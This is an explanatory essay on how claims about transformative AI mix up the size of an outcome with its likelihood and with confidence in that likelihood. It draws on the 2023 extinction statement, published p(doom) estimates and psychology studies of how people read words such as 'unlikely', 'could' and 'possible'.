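# Magnitude and Confidence in Claims about Transformative AI

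## What does a claim about transformative AI assert?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for better or worse. Some researchers, company heads and critics claim that it could kill everyone, others that it could take over most paid work or cure most diseases, and a fair number hold more than one of these views.

Every claim about transformative AI has a magnitude, which is the size of the claimed outcome, such as the number of people killed or the share of work automated. Magnitude is usually called severity when the outcome is harmful. Likelihood is the probability that the outcome happens, and confidence in the estimate is the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. A speaker can give any one of these without the others.

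Magnitude is the easiest part of a claim to picture. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, sorts harms by size. Local harms affect particular people or communities. Catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of the world's population, but civilisation can recover. Existential harms, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, allow no recovery. The size of a harm does not indicate how likely it is. For example, car crashes involving self-driving systems are among the smaller harms, and they have already happened.

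Likelihood is harder to define, because there are no past cases of AI ending the world to count. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which grew out of work on nuclear safety, explains what a probability can mean for an event that happens once or never. Suppose someone is about to draw a coupon, blindfolded, from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They have a certain degree of belief that the number will be 632 or lower, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability 0.632". Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has the same degree of belief that the horse will win.

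People use "confident" both for how likely they think something is and for how much they trust that estimate. Someone who says "I'm confident AI will automate most office work" is calling the outcome likely, while someone who says "I'm confident the chance is about one in ten" is calling it unlikely and claiming good grounds for the estimate. Kaplan and Garrick encountered this confusion in risk analysis. They had defined probability as a state of confidence, and whenever an analyst presented a curve of how likely each level of damage was, somebody would ask how confident the analyst was in the curve. They thought this question was unanswerable if taken literally, since it was about confidence in a state of confidence. But they also saw a sensible question behind it and expanded their definition to answer it. Instead of one frequency for an accident, the analyst gives a range of possible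 frequencies with a probability for each. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts now have separate official vocabularies for likelihood and confidence.

A probability also needs a period and a set of conditions, or nobody can compare it with another. Grey and Segerie report an estimate, drawn from economic models, that human wages have roughly a 33% chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. The outcome is the same and the number doubles. Conditions can matter just as much. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk how probable it was that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Somebody who expects strict regulation could answer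 60% to that question and 10% to the same question without the assumption, and be perfectly consistent. (Kestin and Soares set no period, so an answer might refer to this decade or to the next thousand years.)

### The same 10% on two different footings

Suppose an event happens if a fair ten-sided die lands on 1. Its chance is 10%. Now suppose the event is the failure of a new machine, and an engineer has two models of the machine that seem equally credible. Under the optimistic model the chance of failure is 1%, under the pessimistic one 19%. Giving each model half the weight yields

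0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%.

A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $10 on average in either case, so anyone who goes by average winnings should pay the same for both tickets.

Many people would not pay the same price for the two tickets. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a problem in which an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experimental subjects prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. Some philosophers defend the preference for known odds as a reasonable response to thin evidence, and some experiments suggest it is less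 common than its fame implies. The equal price for the two tickets holds for a bettor who cares only about the average payout.

Evidence can change the estimate for the machine but not for the die. If the machine runs once and fails, the engineer should give more weight to the pessimistic model, under which a failure was nineteen times as probable. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, that model's weight rises from 50% to 95%, and the chance of failure on the next run rises from 10% to 18.1%. If the machine runs without fault, the pessimistic model's weight falls to 45% and the chance of failure falls to 9.1%. The die's probability stays at 10% however often anyone rolls it, because the example stipulates that the die is fair.

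This is also why the two tickets have equal value only as a one-off bet. The chance of rolling a 1 twice in a row is 1%, but the chance that the machine fails twice is 1.81%, the average of 1% squared and 19% squared. The machine's chance is higher because a first failure is a sign that the machine is a bad one.

We can't estimate the probability of extinction by repeating trials and counting outcomes, so the evidence has to bear on the models used to estimate it. Such evidence might come from experiments on whether AI systems hide what they are doing. If a 10% estimate gives equal weight to a 1% model and a 19% model, a finding nine times as probable under the 1% model would lower the estimate to 2.8%.

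Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, uses "resilience" to mean an estimate's tendency not to change. Someone might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to it being before noon in a place they have never heard of, but a few seconds on the internet would move the second estimate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Lewis recommends giving the exact number and saying how far it might move, as with a 12% chance of famine that five more hours of work would probably shift by six points. Rounding the estimate to "pretty unlikely" loses information and still doesn't tell the listener how firm it is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *credal resilience* points out that new information is usually worth more to someone whose estimate has low resilience, because it is more likely to change the estimate.

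Weak grounds for an estimate are not a reason to lower it. The engineer's 10% estimate for the machine could as easily rise to 19% as fall to 1%. If the engineer knew which way it would move, the estimate should already have changed.

### A sentence about extinction

The best-known short claim about AI's dangers is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

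That sentence includes an outcome, extinction, and a priority, but it gives no probability, time period, or condition, and it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

The word "risk" can seem to imply a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of the word, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur and the probability of such an event. Even a reader who takes "the risk of extinction" to mean a probability is not given a number. Kaplan and Garrick would call what the signatories described a hazard, which is a list of scenarios and their consequences. A risk, in their terms, also includes the probability of each scenario.

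The Center for AI Safety kept the statement brief to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The signatories would probably not have agreed on a figure. In AI circles, a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). Grey and Segerie's list of well-known p(doom) estimates includes four signatories: Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, at over 80%, Bengio at 20%, Hinton at 10–20% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%.

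These figures are rougher than they look. Grey and Segerie took them from secondary sources, including Wikipedia, and warn that many of the speakers give no time period. Speakers also mean different things by "doom", such as extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both answer 20% may be estimating the chances of different outcomes. The public argument over extinction odds in September 2026 was about numbers of this kind.

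The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserving about the same effort. The headlines surprised him. The BBC's, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", reported the outcome but left out the comparison of priorities. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also differed somewhat from the text. It described the risk of extinction as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the risks rather than their priority.

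The lack of a time frame also caused a dispute. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* during a pandemic and a war in Ukraine, and asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a way off, and Schneier agreed. The signed sentence alone cannot settle the question, because it fits a danger five years away as well as one a century away.

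Hopeful claims of similar size have the same gaps. Grey and Segerie write that "Properly developed AI systems could help solve humanity's greatest challenges", and their examples are curing diseases, reversing environmental damage and eliminating poverty, which would affect billions of people. They give no probability or time period. Their claim also depends on AI being "properly developed", and readers cannot turn it into a forecast without knowing how likely that is. The magnitude is less definite than that of extinction, because "help" could cover anything from a decisive contribution to a marginal one.

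### Urging action against something improbable

Schneier's signature looks odd only if we assume that people should act on what they expect to happen. The usual way to weigh a harm is by its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the expected loss is the average number of deaths. The figures below are invented.

| Claimed outcome | Magnitude | Likelihood | Expected loss |
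|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide disaster | 1 billion deaths | 0.1% | 1 million deaths |
| Regional disaster | 2 million deaths | 50% | 1 million deaths |

Someone who warns of the worldwide disaster thinks it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A measure that halved that chance would still save 500,000 lives on average, as many as a measure that halved the chance of the regional disaster. If the two measures cost the same, neither is better in terms of expected loss.

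Kaplan and Garrick wanted to define risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than probability times consequence, because multiplying equates a rare huge accident with a common small one, which they thought "clearly not the same thing at all". The distinction matters particularly for extinction. After a regional disaster, people can find out what went wrong and build better safeguards. Grey and Segerie note that an existential catastrophe rules this out, and that some researchers therefore argue for working on prevention even if the probability is low. Expected loss alone does not capture that difference or include the cost of acting. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that nobody can call a risk acceptable or unacceptable without considering the costs and benefits that come with it.

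The Harvard survey shows how common Schneier's position may be. Kestin and Soares asked separately about the likelihood of catastrophe, confidence in that estimate, and priority, using the exact wording of the 2023 statement for the priority question. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both rounds agreed with the statement. Only 57% put the chance of catastrophe at 40% or higher, and the rest chose answers labeled with the word "unlikely". So at least a third of the sample must have called the outcome both unlikely and a global priority. Only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimate. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by one of its authors, so the percentages can't be generalized to the public. But they show that agreement with the statement is poor evidence of how likely a person thinks catastrophe is.

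One way to misread a claim about transformative AI is to mistake the size of the predicted effect for confidence that it will happen. For example, a reader might learn that hundreds of experts have warned about extinction and conclude that they expect it, or an investor might hear that AI could cure most diseases and plan as if it will.

Critics sometimes reject a large claim as if the speaker had been certain of it. A critic who answers the 2023 statement by arguing that AI will probably not kill everyone is making a point Hinton already accepts, since he puts the chance at 10–20%. To disagree with him, the critic would have to argue that the chance is far smaller or that the estimate has no real basis. A critic could also accept the number and argue that the effort would do more good elsewhere, which is close to what Lazar, Howard and Narayanan did. The argument that humanity will probably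 survive does directly answer the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, whom Grey and Segerie list at above 95% and at 99.9%.

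## Do people think a worse outcome is more likely?

The severity effect is the tendency to read or report the same stated likelihood as higher when the outcome is worse. If the effect applies to AI, someone who reads that extinction is "unlikely" will infer a higher probability than someone who reads that mass unemployment is "unlikely", even if both writers meant 10%. Psychologists have looked for the effect in forecasts about illness, storms and rising seas. They have usually found it, but two of the early experiments also showed signs of the reverse.

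### Warts, a hurricane and a drowning island

In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked people to guess what number a doctor had in mind when describing the chance of a medical condition. The doctor used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", for warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. At first people gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. This doesn't count against the severity effect, because serious conditions are usually rarer, and people consider how common an event usually is (its base rate) when they interpret a vague phrase. For example, a "slight chance" of rain suggests a higher number in London than in Madrid. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports that professional weather forecasters do something similar when they interpret medical forecasts containing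 words such as "possible".

When Weber and Hilton then told people that the conditions were equally common, the numbers rose with severity until the conditions became life-threatening, then started to fall. The rise is the severity effect, but the fall is at least as relevant to AI, since the AI claims that get the most attention are about deaths.

Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), studied speakers as well as hearers by surveying 152 science undergraduates at Boston University. Half the students played a television weather presenter who knew that an event had a 10% chance and had to pick one of seven phrases for it, from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and had to pick one of seven probability ranges. In each half, some students read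 about a hurricane devastating Boston and the rest about a few early snow flurries.

The presenters tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more presenters chose "medium likelihood" or higher for the hurricane, and more chose "very unlikely" or lower for the snow. The viewers' most common answer was lower for the hurricane (1–10%) than for the snow (10–33%). Patt and Schrag concluded that people expect some exaggeration about dangerous events and correct for it. A presenter who exaggerates and a viewer who discounts can then end up with about the same number. But if an expert uses the same words for every event, however dangerous, that viewer will still correct for exaggeration and end up with too low a number for the hurricane.

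A simpler explanation for the viewers' answers is that hurricanes are rarer than snow. (Snow in Boston on September 8 is also rare, but it probably sounded more ordinary.) Rarity explains the presenters' choice of words less well. Windschitl and Weber, in *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?* (1999), told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who thought the traveller was going to Calcutta, where malaria is more common, tended to choose phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought the destination was Honolulu preferred weaker ones such as "quite unlikely". If rarity had worked the same way in Boston, the presenters should have chosen weaker words for the hurricane.

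In a 2011 study by the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner, participants read that a three-foot rise in sea level around an island was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would submerge the island, and in the other high cliffs protected it. How far the sea rises doesn't depend on whether an island has cliffs, so the base rate was the same in both versions. Participants who read that the island would disappear took the phrase to mean a higher probability. This is stronger evidence for the severity effect among hearers than the hurricane case is against it, because only the consequences changed.

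### What weather forecasters did, and what they said they would do

People who work with probabilities for a living might be harder to sway. British psychologists and weather agencies in Southeast Asia tested this with 363 weather professionals in two studies published in 2024. The forecasters read about an impact of heavy rain or flooding and its chance of happening, given as a range such as 20–40%. They then issued a warning by clicking one cell of a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. A forecaster could therefore stress how bad the impact would be without changing the likelihood.

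Many forecasters still rated more severe impacts as more likely, but the pattern differed by country in a way that is hard to explain. In the first study, with 150 people, forecasters in the Philippines chose higher likelihood categories for more severe impacts and forecasters in Indonesia did not. In the second, with 213 people, the effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines.

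The researchers tentatively suggested that the effect was missing in Malaysia and the Philippines because forecasters there took the survey in English, which was not their first language. But the Philippine forecasters had also used English in the first study, when the effect did appear. A more important factor may be that the recruitment email for the second study in the Philippines mistakenly revealed the research questions. These results don't justify conclusions about which countries' forecasters are prone to the effect. In every country in both studies, forecasters tended to choose a higher likelihood category for impacts they judged more severe. This correlation is weaker evidence than a difference the researchers produced by changing the severity themselves.

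In the second study, forecasters also issued two warnings for an event, one three days before and another one day before. In some cases the expected impact dropped from "severe" to "significant" between the two warnings, and in others it rose from "minor" to "significant". The evidence at the second warning was of the same kind in both cases, but forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam gave a higher likelihood if the earlier forecast had been for a severe impact. They may have had a reason, since an earlier forecast can still contain some information. But if the same thing happens with AI, a frightening early estimate could keep influencing people after its author has revised it.

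The same forecasters then translated warnings on the grid into percentages. In Indonesia and Vietnam, they gave higher percentages when the impact was severe, at every level of likelihood. A forecaster can therefore pick a higher likelihood category because the flood would be bad, and a reader can then give that category a higher percentage for the same reason. The results gave no sign that the forecasters, when reading warnings, corrected for having picked higher categories when writing them.

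Few forecasters endorsed giving a higher likelihood to an impact because it was severe. The researchers asked each forecaster how they would warn of a severe impact that was no likelier than a minor one. They could change only the severity in the warning, or raise the likelihood too. Only 17% in Malaysia chose to raise the likelihood, 19% in Indonesia and the Philippines, and 32% in Vietnam. Yet 61% of the Indonesian forecasters and 79% of the Vietnamese had, on balance, given severe impacts higher likelihoods in the main task. What forecasters said about their strategy had almost no correlation with what they had done (r = 0.03). The strategy questions were something of an afterthought in the study, so this result needs repeating, but it suggests that asking experts whether severity affected their estimates is a poor way to find out.

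### Why severity might raise the number

A doctor who says "you will possibly go deaf" may be unsure, or may be sure and trying to be kind. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), argued that this ambiguity explains the whole effect. People soften bad news with words like "possibly", and listeners know this. The worse the news, the more listeners suspect that the speaker is being tactful, and the higher the probability they infer.

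Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested this on 810 people in France, who imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well "possibly" fitted each of ten percentages from 10% to 100%. The best-fitting value averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness, a small difference (d = 0.23). Participants then said whether they thought the doctor had been unsure or tactful.

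| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-fitting value among those who heard tact | 71% | 74% |
| Best-fitting value among those who heard uncertainty | 57% | 55% |

Within each row, where participants interpreted the doctor the same way, the estimates for the two conditions are close. Most of the eight-point gap comes from the difference in how many people thought the doctor was being tactful. If 60% of participants had thought so about insomnia as well, and the estimates in each group had stayed the same, the average for insomnia would have been about 65%. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was expressing uncertainty about both conditions, the severity effect disappeared.

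One weakness in this evidence is that participants explained the doctor's motives after giving their ratings, so some may have rated deafness highly for another reason and then settled on tact as the explanation. Politeness also doesn't easily explain the results of other experiments. A sentence about sea level and an island isn't a gentle way of breaking bad news to the reader. Tact should also lead speakers to choose softer words for worse events, but the Boston presenters and many of the Southeast Asian forecasters chose stronger ones.

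Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a different mechanism. An event that matters to someone makes them tense or excited, and they mistake that feeling for a sign that the event is likely. Because hope is as exciting as fear, the theory predicts that people will overrate the chances of both good and bad outcomes, compared with outcomes they don't care about. Vosgerau reported support from four studies, the last of them with soccer fans. The theory could have explained inflated estimates of both doom and utopia from AI. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the findings, and when they pooled the data, the balance of evidence favoured no effect. The arousal account would need new evidence before it could be relied on.

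The asymmetric loss account fits the island best. It considers the harm each kind of error can do. Underestimating the chance of a flood can lead to deaths, while overestimating it may only waste some sandbags, so it makes sense to err on the high side.

Suppose someone takes "unlikely" to mean anything from 5% to 30%, with every value in that range equally plausible, and needs one number to plan by. If overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, the best choice is the middle of the range, 17.5%. Suppose instead that each percentage point of overestimation does 1 unit of harm and each point of underestimation does 4. Raising the estimate by a point then avoids 4 units of harm if the true value is higher and adds 1 unit if it is lower, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance that the true value is higher is more than one in five. That chance falls to one in five at 25%, four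 fifths of the way up the range, so 25% is the best choice.

| Number the hearer plans by | Average cost of being too low | Average cost of being too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 12.5 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A hearer can therefore sensibly take "unlikely" to mean 17.5% for a harmless event and 25% for a dangerous one, without misunderstanding the word. The gap is wider when the word is vaguer. If the hearer took "unlikely" to mean 15–20%, the middle would still be 17.5%, but the best estimate for the dangerous event would be only 19%. Severity can change an estimate most when the grounds for it are weak, as they are for the chance of extinction from AI.

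Asymmetric loss can also lower the number. If overestimating were four times as bad as underestimating, the best choice would be 10%. A forecaster whose red warning would shut down a city might well choose a lower number for this reason.

The 25% misleads anyone who takes it for a plain estimate, because the hearer's average probability is still 17.5%. If 1,000 people would die, the expected loss is 175 lives, but multiplying 1,000 by 25% gives 250. This counts the severity twice, once in the deaths and once in the probability. The same thing can happen when a cautious person passes the number on to another cautious person, who adds a margin of their own.

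The island experiment and the forecasters' warnings both fit asymmetric loss, but neither measured how costly people thought each kind of error would be. Severity has also raised people's readings of exact percentages. Asymmetric loss can explain this only if hearers doubt the percentage, because a number they fully trust leaves no range of probabilities to choose from. It also doesn't explain why the readings in Weber and Hilton's experiment fell for life-threatening conditions.

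A listener's beliefs about the speaker may matter as much as the consequences. Patients who think their doctor is softening bad news will adjust the number upwards, while viewers who think a weather presenter is exaggerating will adjust it downwards. Both groups are reacting to how bad the outcome is, but the patients end up with a higher probability than the speaker meant and the viewers with a lower one.

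### When the probability drops out

Some people who refuse to fly after a plane crash admit that the risk is tiny. The severity effect can't explain their refusal, because they don't overestimate the likelihood of a crash. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in his 2002 paper *Probability Neglect*. He wrote that people with strong emotions tend to focus on how bad an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is.

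To test for the severity effect, a researcher keeps the stated likelihood fixed, changes the severity and asks people to put a number on the likelihood. To test for probability neglect, the researcher keeps the outcome fixed, changes the likelihood and checks whether people's choices change enough. Someone who treats a 1% chance of a disaster almost the same as a 99% chance is neglecting probability, even if they can repeat both numbers correctly.

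Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 35% when the prize was certain and by 70% when there was only a 1% chance of getting it. Rottenstreich and Hsee attributed this to emotional prizes losing less of their appeal than money does as the odds get worse. *Dreadful possibilities, neglected probabilities* describes how they also asked people what they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty. Some participants faced a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance. Going by average losses, avoiding the penalty is worth 20 cents at a 1% chance and $19.80 at 99%, and the price of avoiding the shock ought to rise about as steeply. According to Sunstein, the findings suggest that people greatly neglect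 differences in probability when an outcome produces strong emotions.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports that people wanted no more money to accept a shock that was certain than to accept a 1% chance of one. In another experiment, people read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause. Those facing a risk ten times higher than others would pay no more to remove it.

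The kiss experiment did not replicate. When researchers at many sites repeated it with 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% chose it when it was certain, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Real shocks also seem to distort how people treat probabilities less than imaginary ones do. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries whose losing outcomes were electric shocks, and they weighted the probabilities much as people in other studies had done with money. People are somewhat insensitive to probability even when only money is at stake. For instance, they react more to a rise from 0% to 1% than to one from 36% to 37%. It is unclear how much strong emotion adds to this insensitivity.

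Sunstein wrote that large differences in probability often do change people's behaviour, though by less than the standard theory predicts. He also wrote that people pay more attention to probability when they can see the downsides of ignoring it. For example, frequent flyers, who spend a lot of time in security queues, seem less willing to accept delays to reduce a very small risk.

Putting a number in a warning about AI should help if readers are inflating the probability they attach to "unlikely", because it leaves them less room to choose a value. It may do little good if they are neglecting probability, since they would then respond to a 1% chance of extinction in much the same way as to a 20% chance, though only the second is close to what Hinton and Bengio have in mind.

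### Cures, profits and claims about AI

Hoping for an outcome can also make people think it is more likely, though most of the evidence is about people's own forecasts rather than how they interpret someone else's words. Sports fans are much more likely than neutral observers to predict that their team will win. Simmons and Massey (2012) found this even when correct predictions paid well, and many of the fans appeared to believe their predictions.

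In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people charts of a financial asset's past prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. Some participants also received an award that grew as the later price rose, and others received one that shrank as it rose. Those who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who stood to gain from a low one. They had a reason to do the opposite, since a low prediction would have earned them the accuracy bonus when their award was small. The bias was smaller for charts that left people less uncertain, but paying more for accuracy did not reduce it.

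These results seem to conflict with the severity effect. If people believe what they would like to be true, they should give bad outcomes a lower likelihood, but readers of the island story gave them a higher one. One possible reason is that the participants had different tasks. A fan is predicting something they care about, whereas someone reading "unlikely" is working out what another person meant and how careful to be. Asymmetric loss could push readings of a hopeful claim either way. An investor has reason to err high on the chance of a cancer cure if they dread missing out on it, but low if its failure would ruin them. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that people overestimate the chance of a miracle, even if they overestimate the chance of disaster.

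None of the experiments in this section used a claim about AI. The outcomes were illnesses, storms, a drowned island, shocks, kisses, football matches and asset prices, most of which participants could easily picture. Extinction is far more severe than any of these, and Weber and Hilton's results give a reason not to assume that the effect keeps growing with severity. In their survey at Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked about the likelihood of only one outcome, so their results can't show whether the effect extends to claims about AI.

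In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment, participants took "possibly" to mean a probability eight percentage points higher when the outcome was more severe. A shift of that size could turn 10% into 18%, which is a serious error for a policymaker, but it could not turn 10% into a firm expectation. If many readers of a warning about AI conclude that its author expects humanity to die, the severity effect is unlikely to be the main cause. Other habits of language may contribute, including the extremity effect, the tendency to use "possible" and "can" for outcomes at the edge of the range.

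An AI version of the island experiment would be easy to run. Participants could read that an AI system controlling a power grid is "unlikely" to fail this winter, then estimate the probability of failure. In one version, engineers can restore the power by hand within minutes, and in the other, a failure would leave a city without heat for weeks. The failure is the same in both, so any difference in the estimates would come from the consequences. The study could also vary the speaker, which the island experiment did not do. Participants should raise their estimates if they think the company selling the system plays down its faults, and lower them if they think a campaigner exaggerates those faults.

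## What do listeners hear in "could", "unlikely" and "10%"?

Imagine that an economist runs 100 projections of how many of today's jobs AI will automate within ten years.

| Share of jobs automated | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projections | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

When a journalist asks for one sentence, the economist says, "AI could automate half of all jobs within ten years." This is true because ten of the projections show it. But a reader who concludes that AI will probably automate half of all jobs has overestimated a 10% chance by a factor of at least five, which is more than the severity effect could explain.

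Psychologists have studied sentences like the economist's, mostly with laptop batteries, shrinking jeans and rising seas. Applying their results to AI is an inference.

### "Can" and the top of the range

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people ranges of outcomes and asked them to write natural sentences containing "can" or "will". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, for example, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range whether the outcome was good or bad, a pattern called the extremity effect. Yet people who read "can" statements took the outcome to be probable, so the word leads to misunderstanding even when speaker and listener both use it normally.

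"Possible" has the same problem. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), about three quarters of participants completed sentences like "it is possible that the battery will last ... hours" with the highest value, which typically occurs in only 5–10% of cases. But a separate group of students who read that it was "possible" for a battery to last three hours put the probability at 53% on average. Most of the people writing the sentences also chose to add "up to". The economist probably means "up to half" as well, but a reader who sees only "half" can't tell that it is the maximum.

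In a lecture looking back on this research, Teigen (2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. About 80% of a class completed "it is possible to win ..." with $1,000. When Teigen then gave them "it is almost impossible to win ...", they wrote $1,000 again.

People also usually talk about risk using "can". When Teigen and colleagues asked why mountain climbing or drinking is risky, people always mentioned how bad the result might be, but its probability or frequency less than 15% of the time. Instead they said things like "you can fall and be killed". Someone who says that AI is risky because "it could escape our control" is probably explaining risk in the same way, and may not have a likelihood in mind.

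People don't agree on how much probability "could" conveys. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz that over 5,000 people chose to take. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely.

The extremity effect applies most directly to outcomes that come in amounts, such as jobs, growth rates or years. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, although a speaker may think of it as the top of a range of death tolls. Readers also have views about whether extinction is plausible, whereas they know nothing about an invented brand of battery. So we can't assume that "AI could kill everyone" makes people think of a 50% chance.

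### Speakers who mislead themselves

The economist's table copies the pattern of a graph that Juanchich and Sirota (2017), in *How much will the sea level rise?*, showed to people in the United States. The graph gave projections of sea-level rise by 2100, ranging from 10 to 18 inches, with 10% of the projections at each extreme. Of the participants who completed the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches", 47% chose an extreme value, usually at the top. Participants then estimated the chance that the rise they had chosen would happen.

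On average, the chosen rise appeared in 25% of projections, but participants gave it a 58% chance. Among students in London, the figures were 16% and 49%. Juanchich and Sirota give the example of someone who sees an 18-inch rise in 10% of projections, calls it "possible" and then believes it has a 50% chance. The economist could make the same mistake and leave the interview thinking that losing half of all jobs was about as likely as not.

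These averages probably overstate the error. Some participants may have meant "at least" the rise they chose, since a sea that rises 16 inches has also risen 14. On that reading, the rises chosen in the American experiment had an average chance of 50%, not far below the 58% that people gave. But it doesn't explain the choice of 18 inches, because only 10% of the projections went that high.

Participants who believed more strongly in climate change were no more likely to choose the extreme outcome, which suggests that people don't choose it to alarm others. An economist who says "could automate half" may just be following an ordinary habit of speech.

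### When people choose their own words

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the word and participants supplied the number. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), participants chose both, and the preference for extremes disappeared. Only 15% of the statements named an extreme value. Most people picked the most common outcome and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. The researchers discarded more than a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense, but a second experiment, in which participants chose from lists, gave much the same result. So the extremity effect comes from particular words such as "possible" and "unlikely", not from a general preference for predicting extremes. Given a free choice of word and number, the economist would probably have said, "AI will likely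 automate 30% of jobs."

Even that sentence could mislead. People in the first experiment gave their chosen outcomes a 64% chance on average, when the true figure was about 30%. Misreading the graph doesn't fully explain this error. In a later experiment, participants chose a range of values, and some chose only the most common interval. On average, they estimated the share of batteries or pairs of jeans inside that interval to within about one percentage point, but overestimated the probability of that result by about 40 points.

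One explanation is that people judge an outcome by whether it is typical. Teigen's lecture describes a study of highway costs in which 79% of participants called a narrow middle range "likely", although it had only a 16% chance. Few said the same about the high or low end, which also had a 16% chance. The economist's central forecast of 30% has a 40% chance of being right, so readers who hear "likely" may not expect that it is more likely to be wrong than right.

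Juanchich and colleagues asked 93 people to rank statements about the lowest, average and highest outcomes, all phrased with "will". People found the highest outcome more interesting than the average for both batteries and jeans. They ranked the average as more useful than the highest, but the difference was statistically clear only for jeans. A journalist with the economist's table therefore has some reason to ask about the 50%, even if the 30% would be more useful to readers planning their careers.

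### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

The economist could also have said either of these:

- "It is unlikely that AI will automate half of all jobs."
- "There is a small chance that AI will automate half of all jobs."

"A small chance" and "unlikely" can both describe a 10% probability, but they differ in what psychologists call directionality. "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that the outcome will happen, and "unlikely" to the possibility that it won't. To test a phrase, researchers add "because" and see how people finish the sentence. After "unlikely", a reader might think of mistakes that AI makes or laws that protect jobs, but after "a small chance", of how quickly AI is improving.

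Phrases that suggest similar probabilities can lead people to give different advice. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended the treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Both phrases suggest a probability of about 30–35%.

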